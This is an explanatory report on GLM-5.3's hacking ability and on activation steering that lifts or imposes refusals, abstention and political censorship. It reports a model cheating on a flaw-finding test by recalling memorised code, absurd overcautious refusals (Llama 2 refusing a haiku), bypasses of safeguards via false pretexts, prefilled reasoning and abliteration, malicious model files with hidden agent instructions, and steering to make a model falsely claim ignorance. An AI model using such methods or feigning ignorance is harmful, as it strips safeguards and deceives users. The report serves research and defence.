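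Z.ai, Anthropic and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have each compared GLM-5.3 with American models. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own results for Reuters. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, and Anthropic published its results on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Vonk sets out the detailed figures from Anthropic and CAISI.

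| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete exploits only | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 (Mythos Preview) |
| Anthropic | 100 tasks on open-source software | 4% | 6% (Mythos Preview) |
| CAISI | ExploitBench | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) |
| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | 44.4% (best US score) |

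CyberGym tests whether a model can find security flaws and confirm that they are real. The other tests involve exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into or take control of a system. ExploitBench uses known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at turning them into attacks.

CAISI and Anthropic got very different ExploitBench figures because they counted differently. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial success, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits and divided by the number of attempts. The gap in Anthropic's comparison was six in 410, which could easily be chance if the attempts were independent.

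Anthropic found the model close to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release to the public, while CAISI judged it about four months behind the best American models. Both can be right, because Mythos Preview was already five months old. The gap doesn't seem to be closing quickly. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the previous model came out in June with hacking abilities similar to those of an American model from February, so it was also about four months behind.

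Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3, and Vonk points out that a warning about open weights is convenient for it. But others have also found the model unusually capable. CAISI called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date". Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

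*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several stages that depended on one another. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test, Irregular asked the model to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs examined, the model had drawn on code it had memorised in training. Tests that use well-known software may therefore overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar code.

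In one of Anthropic's trials, GLM-5.3 spent a day looking for flaws in a popular browser, with less than an hour of supervision from a researcher. It found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another trial, a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned a known Chrome bug into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. Vonk reports that this second trial would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

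### What did removing the refusals add?

GLM-5.3 refuses when someone openly asks it to attack a critical system. Fasano and colleagues tried three ways round this in simulated settings, with 50 runs of each:

| Method | Runs in which GLM-5.3 complied |
|---|---|
| Giving the model a false reason for the task | 64% |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning for it | 92% |
| Abliteration | 100% |

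Anthropic's headline finding that attackers can bypass the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time covers all three methods, of which only abliteration changes the weights. Abliteration is far more effective than asking openly. Vonk reports that it cut the share of clearly harmful requests refused from over 90% to between 2% and 12%. Its advantage over the best alternative is much smaller. The gap between 92% and 100% is four runs out of 50, which could be chance.

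For some tasks, removing the refusals would have made no difference. Irregular tested the official version of GLM-5.3, with its safety training intact, and the model refused none of the 13 attacks. Someone with the original weights could still get a lot of help with hacking even if every abliterated copy disappeared from Hugging Face.

Abliteration has practical advantages over the other two methods. A false story has to work again for each new task, while an edit to the weights is permanent and requires no skill from later users. It is also cheap for a model of this size. Anthropic spent $4,400 on about 2,200 hours of graphics-processor time, and estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. This is far above the 2024 estimate for a smaller model, but only one person has to pay it before everyone else can download the result. Edited versions of GLM-5.3 were online within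 days, and Anthropic found that its own edited version scored no lower on science questions.

None of the three methods worked on Claude. The false story failed when Anthropic tried it, and customers can't use the other two because Anthropic does not let them write the model's reasoning or change its weights. Anthropic therefore described GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards". Vonk thinks this description leaves out the two weeks that Z.ai spent on safety work, but accepts that whatever protections Z.ai added could be removed.

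### Has anyone used GLM-5.3 in a serious attack?

On 6 October 2026, more than a month after the weights came out, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued that the predicted harm had not appeared. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that he found little public evidence of serious attacks involving the model and thought this weakened the case for banning open-weight models.

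Lambert's argument is evidence against the idea that releasing such a model leads to disaster within weeks, but it is weaker evidence about the longer term. Attackers have no reason to name the model they used, and an exploit written with GLM-5.3 may not look different from any other. Criminals may also need more than a month to build a new tool into their work. Still, people who think the danger is serious should be able to say what evidence would count against it, and a long period without known attacks should be some evidence.

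In November, the public case for concern still rested mainly on laboratory tests. Stokel-Walker wrote that month that the dangers "aren't hypothetical", but supported this with Anthropic's test results rather than an actual attack. Anthropic says the same abilities can also help people who defend systems. Trusted defenders who got early access to Mythos Preview through a special programme found more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

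People who download edited models also risk downloading malware. Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face found five malicious models, downloaded 2,428 times in total. At least four had "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names. Two contained a trojan, a hidden program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. The other three carried hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). The download count does not prove that the malicious code ran, although Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 "victims".

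The attackers had added the malware to the model files, and it did not rely on abliteration to work. The labels probably served as bait, since people looking for an unrestricted model are used to downloading files from strangers. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but one of the files was still available that day on Ollama, another model-sharing site, where it had 173 downloads.

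## How is steering against hallucination connected to refusal?

A language model hallucinates when it states something false or unsupported as confidently as it would state a fact. For example, if a user asks when a nonexistent basketball player was born, the model can make up a date. Developers train models to decline to answer instead. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) notes that Google included refusals in Gemma 2's training data because they improved its factual accuracy.

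When a model declines to answer because it lacks the information, researchers call this abstention, to distinguish it from refusal on safety grounds. The two overlap inside the model, so steering one can change the other. A vector that makes a model abstain when it lacks the information can also make it abstain on questions about things it has learned.

### Steering towards truthful answers

Some false answers don't come from missing knowledge. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) studied LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight model from Meta, using the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. A classifier using the model's activations distinguished true answers from false ones with accuracy 40 percentage points higher than that of the model's own answers.

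The researchers tried to close this gap by steering. The attention step in each layer has several parallel parts, or heads. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the output of each head, kept the heads where true and false answers were easiest to separate, and found a direction for each one by difference in means. While the model wrote its answer, they changed the output h of each chosen head to

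h′ = h + ασθ

where θ is the direction, σ is how much the head's activations normally vary along it (the standard deviation), and α is the strength. The method adds the same amount every time, so anyone with the weights can also store the change in them permanently.

TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a truthful answer, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by never answering. A second score therefore measures how informative the answers are, and the main result multiplies the two. The table shows both results for LLaMA-7B and for Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of it that other researchers fine-tuned to follow instructions.

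| Model | Truthful, before and after | Truthful × informative, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 45.1% | 30.5% → 42.3% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% |

The difference between the two columns is roughly the share of answers that were truthful but uninformative. For Vicuna, it grew from 4.1 to 14.6 points, so about a third of the improvement in truthfulness came from uninformative answers. For Alpaca, it grew only from 0.2 to 1.5 points. Stronger steering made "I have no comment" more common, and the combined score fell beyond a certain strength.

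Even in 2023, prompting did better than steering. When each method could use 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, LLaMA-7B's combined score was 49.5% with worked examples in the prompt, 43.5% with steering, and 51.4% with both. On three other sets of questions, steering raised accuracy by 1.5 to 4.7 points.

### How a model recognises a name

Inference-time intervention helps little when the model never learned the answer. Ferrando and colleagues looked for activations that distinguish names a model has facts about from names it doesn't. They asked Gemma 2 to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

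They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that respond to one group and not the other:

separation score = share of known names that activate the feature − share of unknown names that activate it

Swapping the two terms gives the score for unknown names. The best features worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on "12 Angry Men", the title of a real film, and another on "20 Angry Men", which doesn't exist.

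The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but their features also affected whether the chat model declined to answer. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name direction made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time. When the researchers removed this direction from the weights, using the same edit that abliteration uses for the refusal direction, the model declined far less often. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

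Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. By default, the mechanism produces a "can't answer" response. According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Claude "only answers questions when something inhibits this default reluctance". Familiar names activate features that inhibit it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* explains that hallucinations can occur when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact requested. This may be why a model sometimes gives false details about a well-known person but declines to answer questions about an obscure one.

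### Raising and lowering the recognition signal

Ferrando and colleagues also examined how Gemma 2 gets from a name to a fact:

1. Early layers combine the parts of the name at its last token.
2. The activation there differs depending on whether the name is known.
3. If the name is known, attention heads in later layers focus on that token and copy facts from it to the place where the answer begins. They pay much less attention to an unknown name.

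The unsteered model declines to answer questions about Wilson Brown, a basketball player the researchers made up. Adding the known-name direction makes the later heads attend more to his name. They have no facts to copy, but the model answers anyway with invented details. Over the 100 questions, however, adding this direction reduced abstention only slightly. Claude behaved similarly when Anthropic's researchers asked about Michael Batkin, another invented person. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that Claude declined at first but began to hallucinate after they injected signals of familiarity.

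The opposite change makes a model claim not to know. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name direction to a question about a famous basketball player, the model declined to answer. Adding the direction reduces later heads' attention to the name, so less information about the player reaches the answer. The facts are still in the weights, and the model can give them again once the steering stops.

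That was a single example, but Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, produced the same effect on a large scale. They began with three kinds of unanswerable question: some lacked the necessary evidence, some were maths problems with no solution, and some rested on a false premise. Difference in means gave a direction for each kind. After scaling these directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ to length 1, they looked for the single direction v, also of length 1, that fits all three best, which is the one that maximises

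(v·d₁)² + (v·d₂)² + (v·d₃)²

They added v to three open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and asked trivia questions the models had answered without steering. With v added, the models abstained on 88% to 93% of these questions. One question asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra). Llama 3.1 replied that there was "no record" of any such person, and Qwen 3.5 called the question's premise false.

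### How well does steering reduce hallucination now?

Steering gives considerable control over how often a model answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B with a confidence vector. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. Persona vectors, which steer character traits, include one for hallucination.

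But a useful method has to make the model decline the questions it would get wrong and keep answering the others. Adding one fixed vector tends to make a model more reluctant to answer anything. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) added abstention directions to the small model Qwen3-4B, which then declined more of the questions it should have answered as well as more of those it shouldn't. Subtracting a vector makes models answer questions they should decline. In Lim's tests, it cut abstention on unanswerable questions from 100% to between 7% and 22%.

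The direction that best detects an unknown name may be the wrong one to steer with. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), one direction separated real names from fake ones perfectly, but steering along it made the model invent more. Turning that direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised one type of refusal from 13% to 60% on a difficult test. The best results came from directions closer to refusal, which suggests that steering against hallucination works partly by making the model refuse.

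Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, retested the unknown-name feature from 2024. The original steering still worked, raising abstention on 400 questions about unknown names from 33% to 79%, but it pushed the feature far above any value it takes on ordinary text. When they set the feature near the top of its normal range, abstention rose by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. The feature may therefore play only a small part in the model's ordinary decision to abstain, and the very large push may affect other parts of the computation. They also cite a 2026 study of a Qwen model in which steering a single feature did not bring the model's confidence closer to its accuracy.

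These results weaken the 2024 explanation of why models abstain, but someone can still use steering to control a model even if that explanation is wrong. In some models, the steering doesn't need to be strong. Che and Li computed a difference-in-means direction for Llama 3.1 8B, then set the activations for questions about known names to the values that unknown names normally have along that direction. This raised abstention by about 40 points, which is 89% of the natural difference between the two groups. The same test on Gemma 2 2B produced only 27% of the difference.

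Other researchers are trying to make abstention more selective. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) sorts questions into known and unknown by whether the model answers them consistently, then trains the model to shift its activations in opposite directions for the two groups. After training, the model needs no steering when it runs. *Dr. No* (2026) applies abstention steering to models that answer questions about images, and aims to keep the answers that the image supports.

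### How abstention overlaps with safety refusal

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals due to ignorance with refusals for safety. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts: a question beyond the model's knowledge, an unsafe request, and an acceptable version of each. They subtracted the model's activations on each acceptable version from its activations on the matching prompt, which gave one direction for ignorance and one for safety.

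In the six models tested, the directions for declining out of ignorance and declining for safety had a cosine similarity of between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were closest. Son and colleagues conclude that a component shared by both directions first leads the model to decline, and that its last few layers determine the reason. In one example, adding the part specific to ignorance made the model cite a lack of knowledge, and adding the part specific to safety made it cite safety concerns.

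Other studies found less overlap. The similarity was between 0.25 and 0.68 in the three models Lim tested. Itai and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.19 in Qwen3-4B, using pairs of prompts that differed only in a phrase or two, such as one naming a real novel and one naming an invented novel. The overlap depends on the model and the prompts.

Even in Qwen3-4B, the overlap was large enough that changing safety refusals affected hallucination. Itai and colleagues asked who played Susie Trenton, an invented character, in a real film. The unsteered model couldn't recall the character. After they subtracted the safety-refusal direction, it named an actress who doesn't exist. Abliteration might therefore make models hallucinate more, which could partly explain why all 13 models in the 2024 refusal experiments did worse on TruthfulQA after the edit. However, Itai's experiment did not test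 edited weights.

Steering a model to abstain less can also make it refuse fewer harmful requests. Lim and colleagues found their abstention direction using only harmless questions, but subtracting it made all three models comply with many harmful requests that they had previously refused. A developer who only wants a model to say "I don't know" less often could weaken its safety training by accident.

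### Professed ignorance as a form of censorship

A censor could use the same control to make a model claim that it has no information about a protest, a court case or a politician, even though it has learned about them. Lim's experiments show that steering can make a model claim ignorance in response to questions it would otherwise answer, and that the wording resembles real ignorance. Between 87% and 96% of the valid replies under the abstention direction cited missing information, uncertainty or a faulty question, while at least 96% of those under the safety-refusal direction cited safety.

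Those experiments suppressed answers on every subject at once, which users would soon notice. To hide one subject, an operator could combine the vector with conditional steering, which applies a vector only when the input meets a chosen condition, such as being about a certain topic. Alternatively, someone could put questions about a forbidden subject among CASAL's "unknown" training examples, which might teach the model to abstain on that subject permanently. Both possibilities are inferences from how the methods work, since none of these studies tried to make a model claim ignorance of a single chosen subject.

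Users would probably find a false claim of ignorance harder to recognise than a refusal, but this is also an inference, because none of the studies tested whether people can tell steered ignorance from the real kind. A refusal shows the user that the model is withholding something, so they can look elsewhere. "I have no record of that" sounds honest, because models often do lack information, particularly about recent or obscure events. It is worse if the model replies that the question rests on a false premise, because it is then denying something that really happened.

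Tests for hallucination might not reveal the problem either. A benchmark that counts every abstention as truthful would give a censored model full credit for the questions it didn't answer. A measure of informativeness would detect widespread abstention, but abstention on one subject would hardly change the average. A tester would need to ask about that subject specifically and compare the replies with those of an unsteered copy or another model.

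Steering a model towards ignorance doesn't always stop it from answering. On the three kinds of question that Lim and colleagues used to find their steering direction, steered Llama 3.1 withheld the answer entirely 97% of the time. Steered Qwen 3.5 did so only 28% of the time, and in another 60% of cases it expressed doubt or rejected the question but still gave an answer.

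## Can steering lift political censorship, and can it impose it?

Many open-weight models from Chinese developers refuse to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, so researchers can test steering on a real case of censorship. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) found that a single vector could make models refuse much less or much more, depending on its sign. They argue that safety training and censorship both aim to stop a model from producing output its trainer doesn't want, and that people call a restriction censorship when they object to it. On this view, safety training and censorship share a mechanism but differ in whose preferences the model enforces.

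If so, a tool that lifts either political censorship or refusals of harmful requests will tend to lift both. Cyberey and Evans accept this and note that their method could help a dissident reach politically censored material and also help a criminal generate phishing messages.

### Can behaviour tell safety from censorship?

Even if safety refusals and political censorship share a mechanism, a model's pattern of refusals might reveal which purpose they serve. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to distinguish the two by removing the harm from a request but keeping its subject. They collected 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, half based on censored tweets and half adapted from prompts that Chinese models are likely to refuse. They then replaced each prompt with a mild question that asked only whether the model could answer questions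 about the topics involved. They argue that a model that declines even this question is avoiding the subject.

GPT-4o refused 37.4% of the original, sensitive prompts and 7.0% of the mild ones. The most useful comparison is between Llama 3.3 70B and a version that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained on the output of its R1 model. DeepSeek's version refused 25.8% of the sensitive prompts, compared with 32.5% for the standard Llama, but it refused 11.8% of the mild prompts, compared with 0.9%. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest refusal rate on the mild prompts, 26.7%, but that figure excludes the 87% of its replies that were irrelevant or nonsensical.

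Yadav and colleagues also tried the reverse, erasing the concept of politics from a model's activations while trying to leave any concept of harm intact. Refusals by Llama 3.1 8B fell from 63% to 15%, which they took as a sign that politics had triggered most of them. But the erasure may instead have damaged the model's ability to process the prompt. The same operation left LlamaGuard 3, a model that screens text for safety, unable to produce usable output.

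*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test, in which 216 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity were set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Only the names of the cities and the government changed. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of those about a foreign country and 28.5% of those about an invented place. Kimi offered a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but pointed the user to official channels instead when the cities were Chinese.

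One possible defence of these refusals is that organising a petition is more dangerous for the user in China. Four American models also refused more often when the setting was China (22.9%) than when it was a foreign country (0.0%). But the Chinese models' refusals followed a pattern that political scientists have found in China's censorship of social media, where censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but suppress attempts to organise people. The models refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of the government, compared with 41.7% of requests only to express opposition to it. For matched non-political activities, asking to organise people raised the refusal rate by just 8 percentage points.

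Overall refusal rates were much less informative. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese and American models on harmful requests and found that the gap in refusal rates between the two groups was 18.4 points wider for political requests than for non-political ones. But randomly reassigning the eight models to the two groups produced a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. Counting refusals would also miss much of the censorship in Chinese, where the Chinese models avoided 23% of political requests without openly refusing them, compared with 2% in English.

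Matched requests can therefore show that a refusal depends on politics, whatever the observer thinks of the restriction, but not whether the restriction is justified. Such a result is also consistent with political and safety refusals sharing a mechanism. A model could detect danger and political sensitivity separately and still refuse both in the same way, much as some models seem to refuse in the same way whether they lack the answer or the request is unsafe.

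### A single control for more or less refusal

Cyberey and Evans built their vector with a weighted form of difference in means. They sampled the opening words of several answers to each prompt, searched them for phrases typical of refusal or compliance, and scored the prompt from −1 (full compliance) to 1 (full refusal). Prompts with scores closer to −1 or 1 counted for more in the averages. Prompts with scores near zero, where the model might refuse or comply, served as a neutral reference point.

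They then changed the activation h to

h′ = h − p + λkv

where v is the vector scaled to length 1, p is the part of h that lies along v as measured from the neutral point, and k is the component at which refusal is almost certain. The coefficient λ normally runs from −1 to 1. Subtracting p removes whatever signal was there, and adding λkv sets a new one. If k is 5, for example, λ = −1 leaves a component of −5 and λ = 1 leaves a component of 5, whatever the starting value.

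With λ at 0, the models refused harmful requests about half the time. The table shows the average probability of refusal, as measured by a separate classifier, at the two ends of the λ range for five of the eight models.

| Model | Harmful requests, λ = −1 | Harmless requests, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.94 → 0.02 | 0.01 → 1.00 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 → 0.11 | 0.01 → 0.93 |
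| Qwen 7B | 0.94 → 0.16 | 0.02 → 0.99 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 0.66 → 0.07 | 0.01 → 0.69 |

Lifting refusals worked well in all five models, but imposing them was less reliable in Llama 2 and Yi. Some imposed refusals were also absurd, so a censor who wanted to go unnoticed would need a more selective method. At λ = 1, Llama 2 refused to write a haiku, saying it could not create content that promotes violence, hate or discrimination. At 0.8, it said it was not a poet but then wrote the haiku. It also refused to write a blog post about talking to strangers, saying it was unethical to talk to them without their consent.

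### Thought suppression in DeepSeek's models

That vector was built from harmful and harmless instructions, so the results above mostly concern safety refusals. To study political censorship, Cyberey and Evans used models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out its working in a marked section before it answers, and the distilled models normally do the same.

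The models often closed the reasoning section without writing anything in it when asked politically sensitive questions, which Cyberey and Evans call thought suppression. This happened on 60% of 1,455 sensitive prompts in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and on 75% in the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models. The rate never rose much above 5% on harmful requests and never exceeded 3% on harmless ones. The models also refused political questions more often than harmful requests. The largest model refused 44% of political questions and 26% of harmful requests.

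Nearly every refusal of a political question came with an empty reasoning section. But between 33% and 44% of the sensitive prompts, depending on the model, were answered without any reasoning, and many of those answers repeated the Chinese government's position. Outright refusals were common on Falun Gong and the Cultural Revolution, while questions about the status of Taiwan and Tibet more often got an official-sounding statement.

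This habit made it easy to find a vector. Immediately after the reasoning section opens, one token signals that the model is about to close it and another that it is about to start reasoning. Cyberey and Evans scored each prompt by the probability of the first token minus that of the second, and used those scores to weight the activations. Steering the 7-billion-parameter model with a negative coefficient made it more likely to reason, and a positive coefficient made it more likely to skip reasoning.

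The effect of this on the answers is less certain, because Cyberey and Evans give only a few examples and don't report refusal rates after steering. Asked what happened in China on 4 June 1989, the unsteered model refused to answer. The steered model described the Tiananmen protests and the government's use of force, but said that the protests began that day (they had begun in April) and mentioned rubber bullets instead of live ammunition. When steering made the model argue for Taiwan's independence, its reasoning included the claim that Taiwan won international recognition as an independent nation in 1971. Taiwan's government actually lost China's seat at the United Nations that year. When a user asked for code words for mocking Xi Jinping, the steered model reasoned about the request and then refused it. Even stronger steering produced only some vague advice.

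Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, checked the link between skipped reasoning and refusal in the 70-billion-parameter distilled model. In a sample of 300 responses, half of them refusals, the model skipped its reasoning in 96% of the refusals, but only 60% of the responses with skipped reasoning were refusals. When forced to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, the model refused three. Skipped reasoning is therefore a good sign of censorship but does not cause a refusal by itself. Reasoning may matter more on sensitive subjects, since the model could describe the Tiananmen protests when Rager and colleagues wrote the start of its reasoning for it.

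### Lifting political refusals and keeping the others

Someone who wants a model to discuss Tiananmen may still want it to refuse to help with fraud. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) tried to remove refusals on political topics while keeping refusals of harmful requests. They work at Multiverse Computing, a company that compresses language models. Searching for stock phrases didn't work for detecting refusals in the newer Qwen models they studied, so they had another language model judge each answer. It counted explicit refusals, government-aligned answers, changes of subject and omissions all as refusals, so the refusal rates below include some slanted answers.

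They found their best vector with a refinement of difference in means:

v ∝ (Σ + εI)⁻¹(m₁ − m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average activations for prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers. Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary among the answered prompts, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. If activations vary a lot in some direction even when the model answers, a difference in that direction is weak evidence of refusal, so the formula gives it less weight. The averages also gave more weight to clearer refusals and clearer answers. The answered prompts included mathematics, programming and ordinary conversation, which helped to separate refusal from the other distinguishing features of political questions.

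| Qwen model | Political prompts refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion parameters, reasoning | 92.35% → 23.82% | 99% → 99% |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning | 81.47% → 34.71% | 98% → 78% |
| 4 billion parameters, no reasoning | 89.12% → 32.65% | 99% → 55% |

The 80-billion-parameter result is the best evidence that steering can lift political censorship without lifting safety refusals. It also counts against a simple version of Cyberey and Evans's argument, because if both kinds of refusal depended entirely on the same signal, removing one should have removed the other. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that the large model represents different kinds of refusal separately and that the small models merge them.

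Selective steering needed a suitable vector as well as a large model. The researchers tried eight combinations of method and training data on the large model, and in all but one its refusals of harmful requests fell to between 81% and 92%. The one clean result also comes from a single test of 100 harmful requests.

García-Ferrero and colleagues considered a refusal rate of 30% to 40% a reasonable target, because some of the 340 political prompts incited insurrection or encouraged acts with severe legal consequences. The steered model's rate was lower, at 23.82%, so it may have answered some requests that the researchers would have wanted it to refuse. Steering also lowered the model's score on a set of engineering questions from 76.9% to 67.7%, while its scores on five other tests dropped by at most 3.4 points.

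García-Ferrero and colleagues describe the new answers as "more truthful and nuanced", but their experiment showed only that the model refused or evaded less. They did not measure whether the answers were true, and they acknowledge that steering cannot supply a point of view missing from the training data.

### Imposing refusal by topic

García-Ferrero and colleagues then reversed the sign of the steering. They asked the large model questions about politics around the world, such as whether the British health service was collapsing or whether the EU would be better off with a different Commission president. The model already refused or evaded 25% of these. Moderate steering raised the figure to nearly 50% and had little effect on general prompts. Stronger steering raised it to 72%, with a modest increase in refusals of general prompts. When the researchers tried to reach 100%, the model refused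 most general prompts too and became largely unusable.

Fixed steering has this limit because it pushes every prompt in the same direction. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest conditional steering as a more robust approach. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a second vector that works as a switch:

h′ = h + f·αv

f = 1 if sim(h, proj_c h) > θ, and 0 otherwise

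The vector v causes refusal, and α sets its strength. The condition vector c represents a kind of prompt, such as requests for legal advice, and proj_c h is the part of the activation that lies along c. The function sim is cosine similarity. If its value exceeds the threshold θ, the operator's software adds the refusal vector for the rest of the answer. Otherwise, the model runs as usual. In some layers the test is reversed, and steering starts when the similarity is below the threshold.

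Lee and colleagues got a condition vector by comparing activations on prompts of the chosen kind with activations on other prompts. They first made a switch for harmful requests in general. With it, Hermes 2 Pro, an open-weight model, refused 83.3% of harmful requests, up from 19.3%, but only 2.4% of harmless ones, up from 1.0%. Adding the refusal vector without the switch made models refuse both kinds of request.

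The switch can also be much narrower. Lee and colleagues made separate condition vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and crime planning, and combined them into rules such as refusing anything about either hate speech or the law. Reversing the comparison made a model refuse everything except one subject. The model also refused kinds of request that were not used to make the vector, including gambling and financial advice. The restriction was more effective when the permitted subject was very different from the rest, so limiting a model to hate speech worked better than limiting it to legal opinions. In most categories, it also worked better than a prompt telling the model to stick to one subject.

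Lee and colleagues did not test political topics, but their method does not depend on the subject. An operator would need one set of prompts about elections or a banned party and another about other things. Their results suggest that a broad topic would be easier to isolate than one protest among many similar ones. Fine distinctions may still be possible. When Liu and colleagues asked three of the Chinese models to classify political criticism instead of helping with it, the models correctly distinguished it from attempts to organise people 95.2% of the time.

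Cyberey and Evans imagine a company that steers its model differently for different customers, so that it refuses more often for children and less often for businesses. The same system could apply different rules to users in different countries, and a user who saw only their own answers would have nothing to compare them with.

Conditional steering might also help to lift censorship safely. Lee and colleagues removed refusals from chosen categories by reversing the sign of the refusal vector. Doing this only for political questions could in principle let the small Qwen models answer them while still refusing to help with fraud, although García-Ferrero and colleagues did not try it.

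A censor may want a model to repeat official positions as well as to stay silent on some topics. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes features in Qwen3-8B that correspond to particular narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. When the researchers turned these features up and asked the non-political question "What's on your mind?", the model produced text in line with those narratives. Turning the features down had no interpretable effect.

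### Do the withheld facts come back?

A model that has stopped refusing may still say something false. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, measured this in two Qwen3 models with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters. They wrote 90 questions on subjects including Falun Gong, Tibet and the treatment of Uyghurs, choosing ones that often drew false answers from the larger model. For each question they compiled a list of facts, more than 1,500 in all, from the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, which does not censor these subjects, and had another model check the facts.

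They asked each question ten times. A fact counted as recovered if the answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it, and as contradicted if the reverse was true. Two of the methods they compared involve activation directions. One used published abliterated versions of the models, which had also been lightly fine-tuned to repair damage. The other added an honesty vector, found by difference in means.

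| Method | 32B: recovered | 32B: contradicted | 8B: recovered | 8B: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 68.8% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| Abliteration | 85.7% | 9.0% | 42.5% | 38.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 84.9% | 9.9% | 39.5% | 37.0% |
| Fine-tuning for honesty | 77.3% | 16.6% | 73.2% | 20.2% |

Both direction-based methods recovered about half of the facts that the larger model had left out or gotten wrong. They recovered much less from the smaller model, where fine-tuning for honesty worked far better. The fine-tuning examples were unrelated to the censored subjects, so the model must have learned the recovered facts earlier.

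The results are less reassuring for someone who asks a question only once. Abliteration cut the smaller model's refusals from 17.6% of answers to 0.6%, but the share of answers that contradicted at least one fact rose from 45.4% to 57.8%. Apparently, many refusals were replaced by answers containing false statements. In the larger model, which refused only 6.4% of the time before abliteration, the share of answers with a contradiction fell from 36.6% to 23.4%. The choice of questions probably disadvantaged abliteration, because Casademunt and colleagues favoured questions that drew falsehoods over questions that the model always refused. They expect abliteration to do best on questions that are always refused.

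Removing refusals therefore works well when a model censors by refusing to answer, but less well when it censors by giving false answers. This distinction is becoming more important because newer Qwen models refuse less but slant their answers more, according to *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026).

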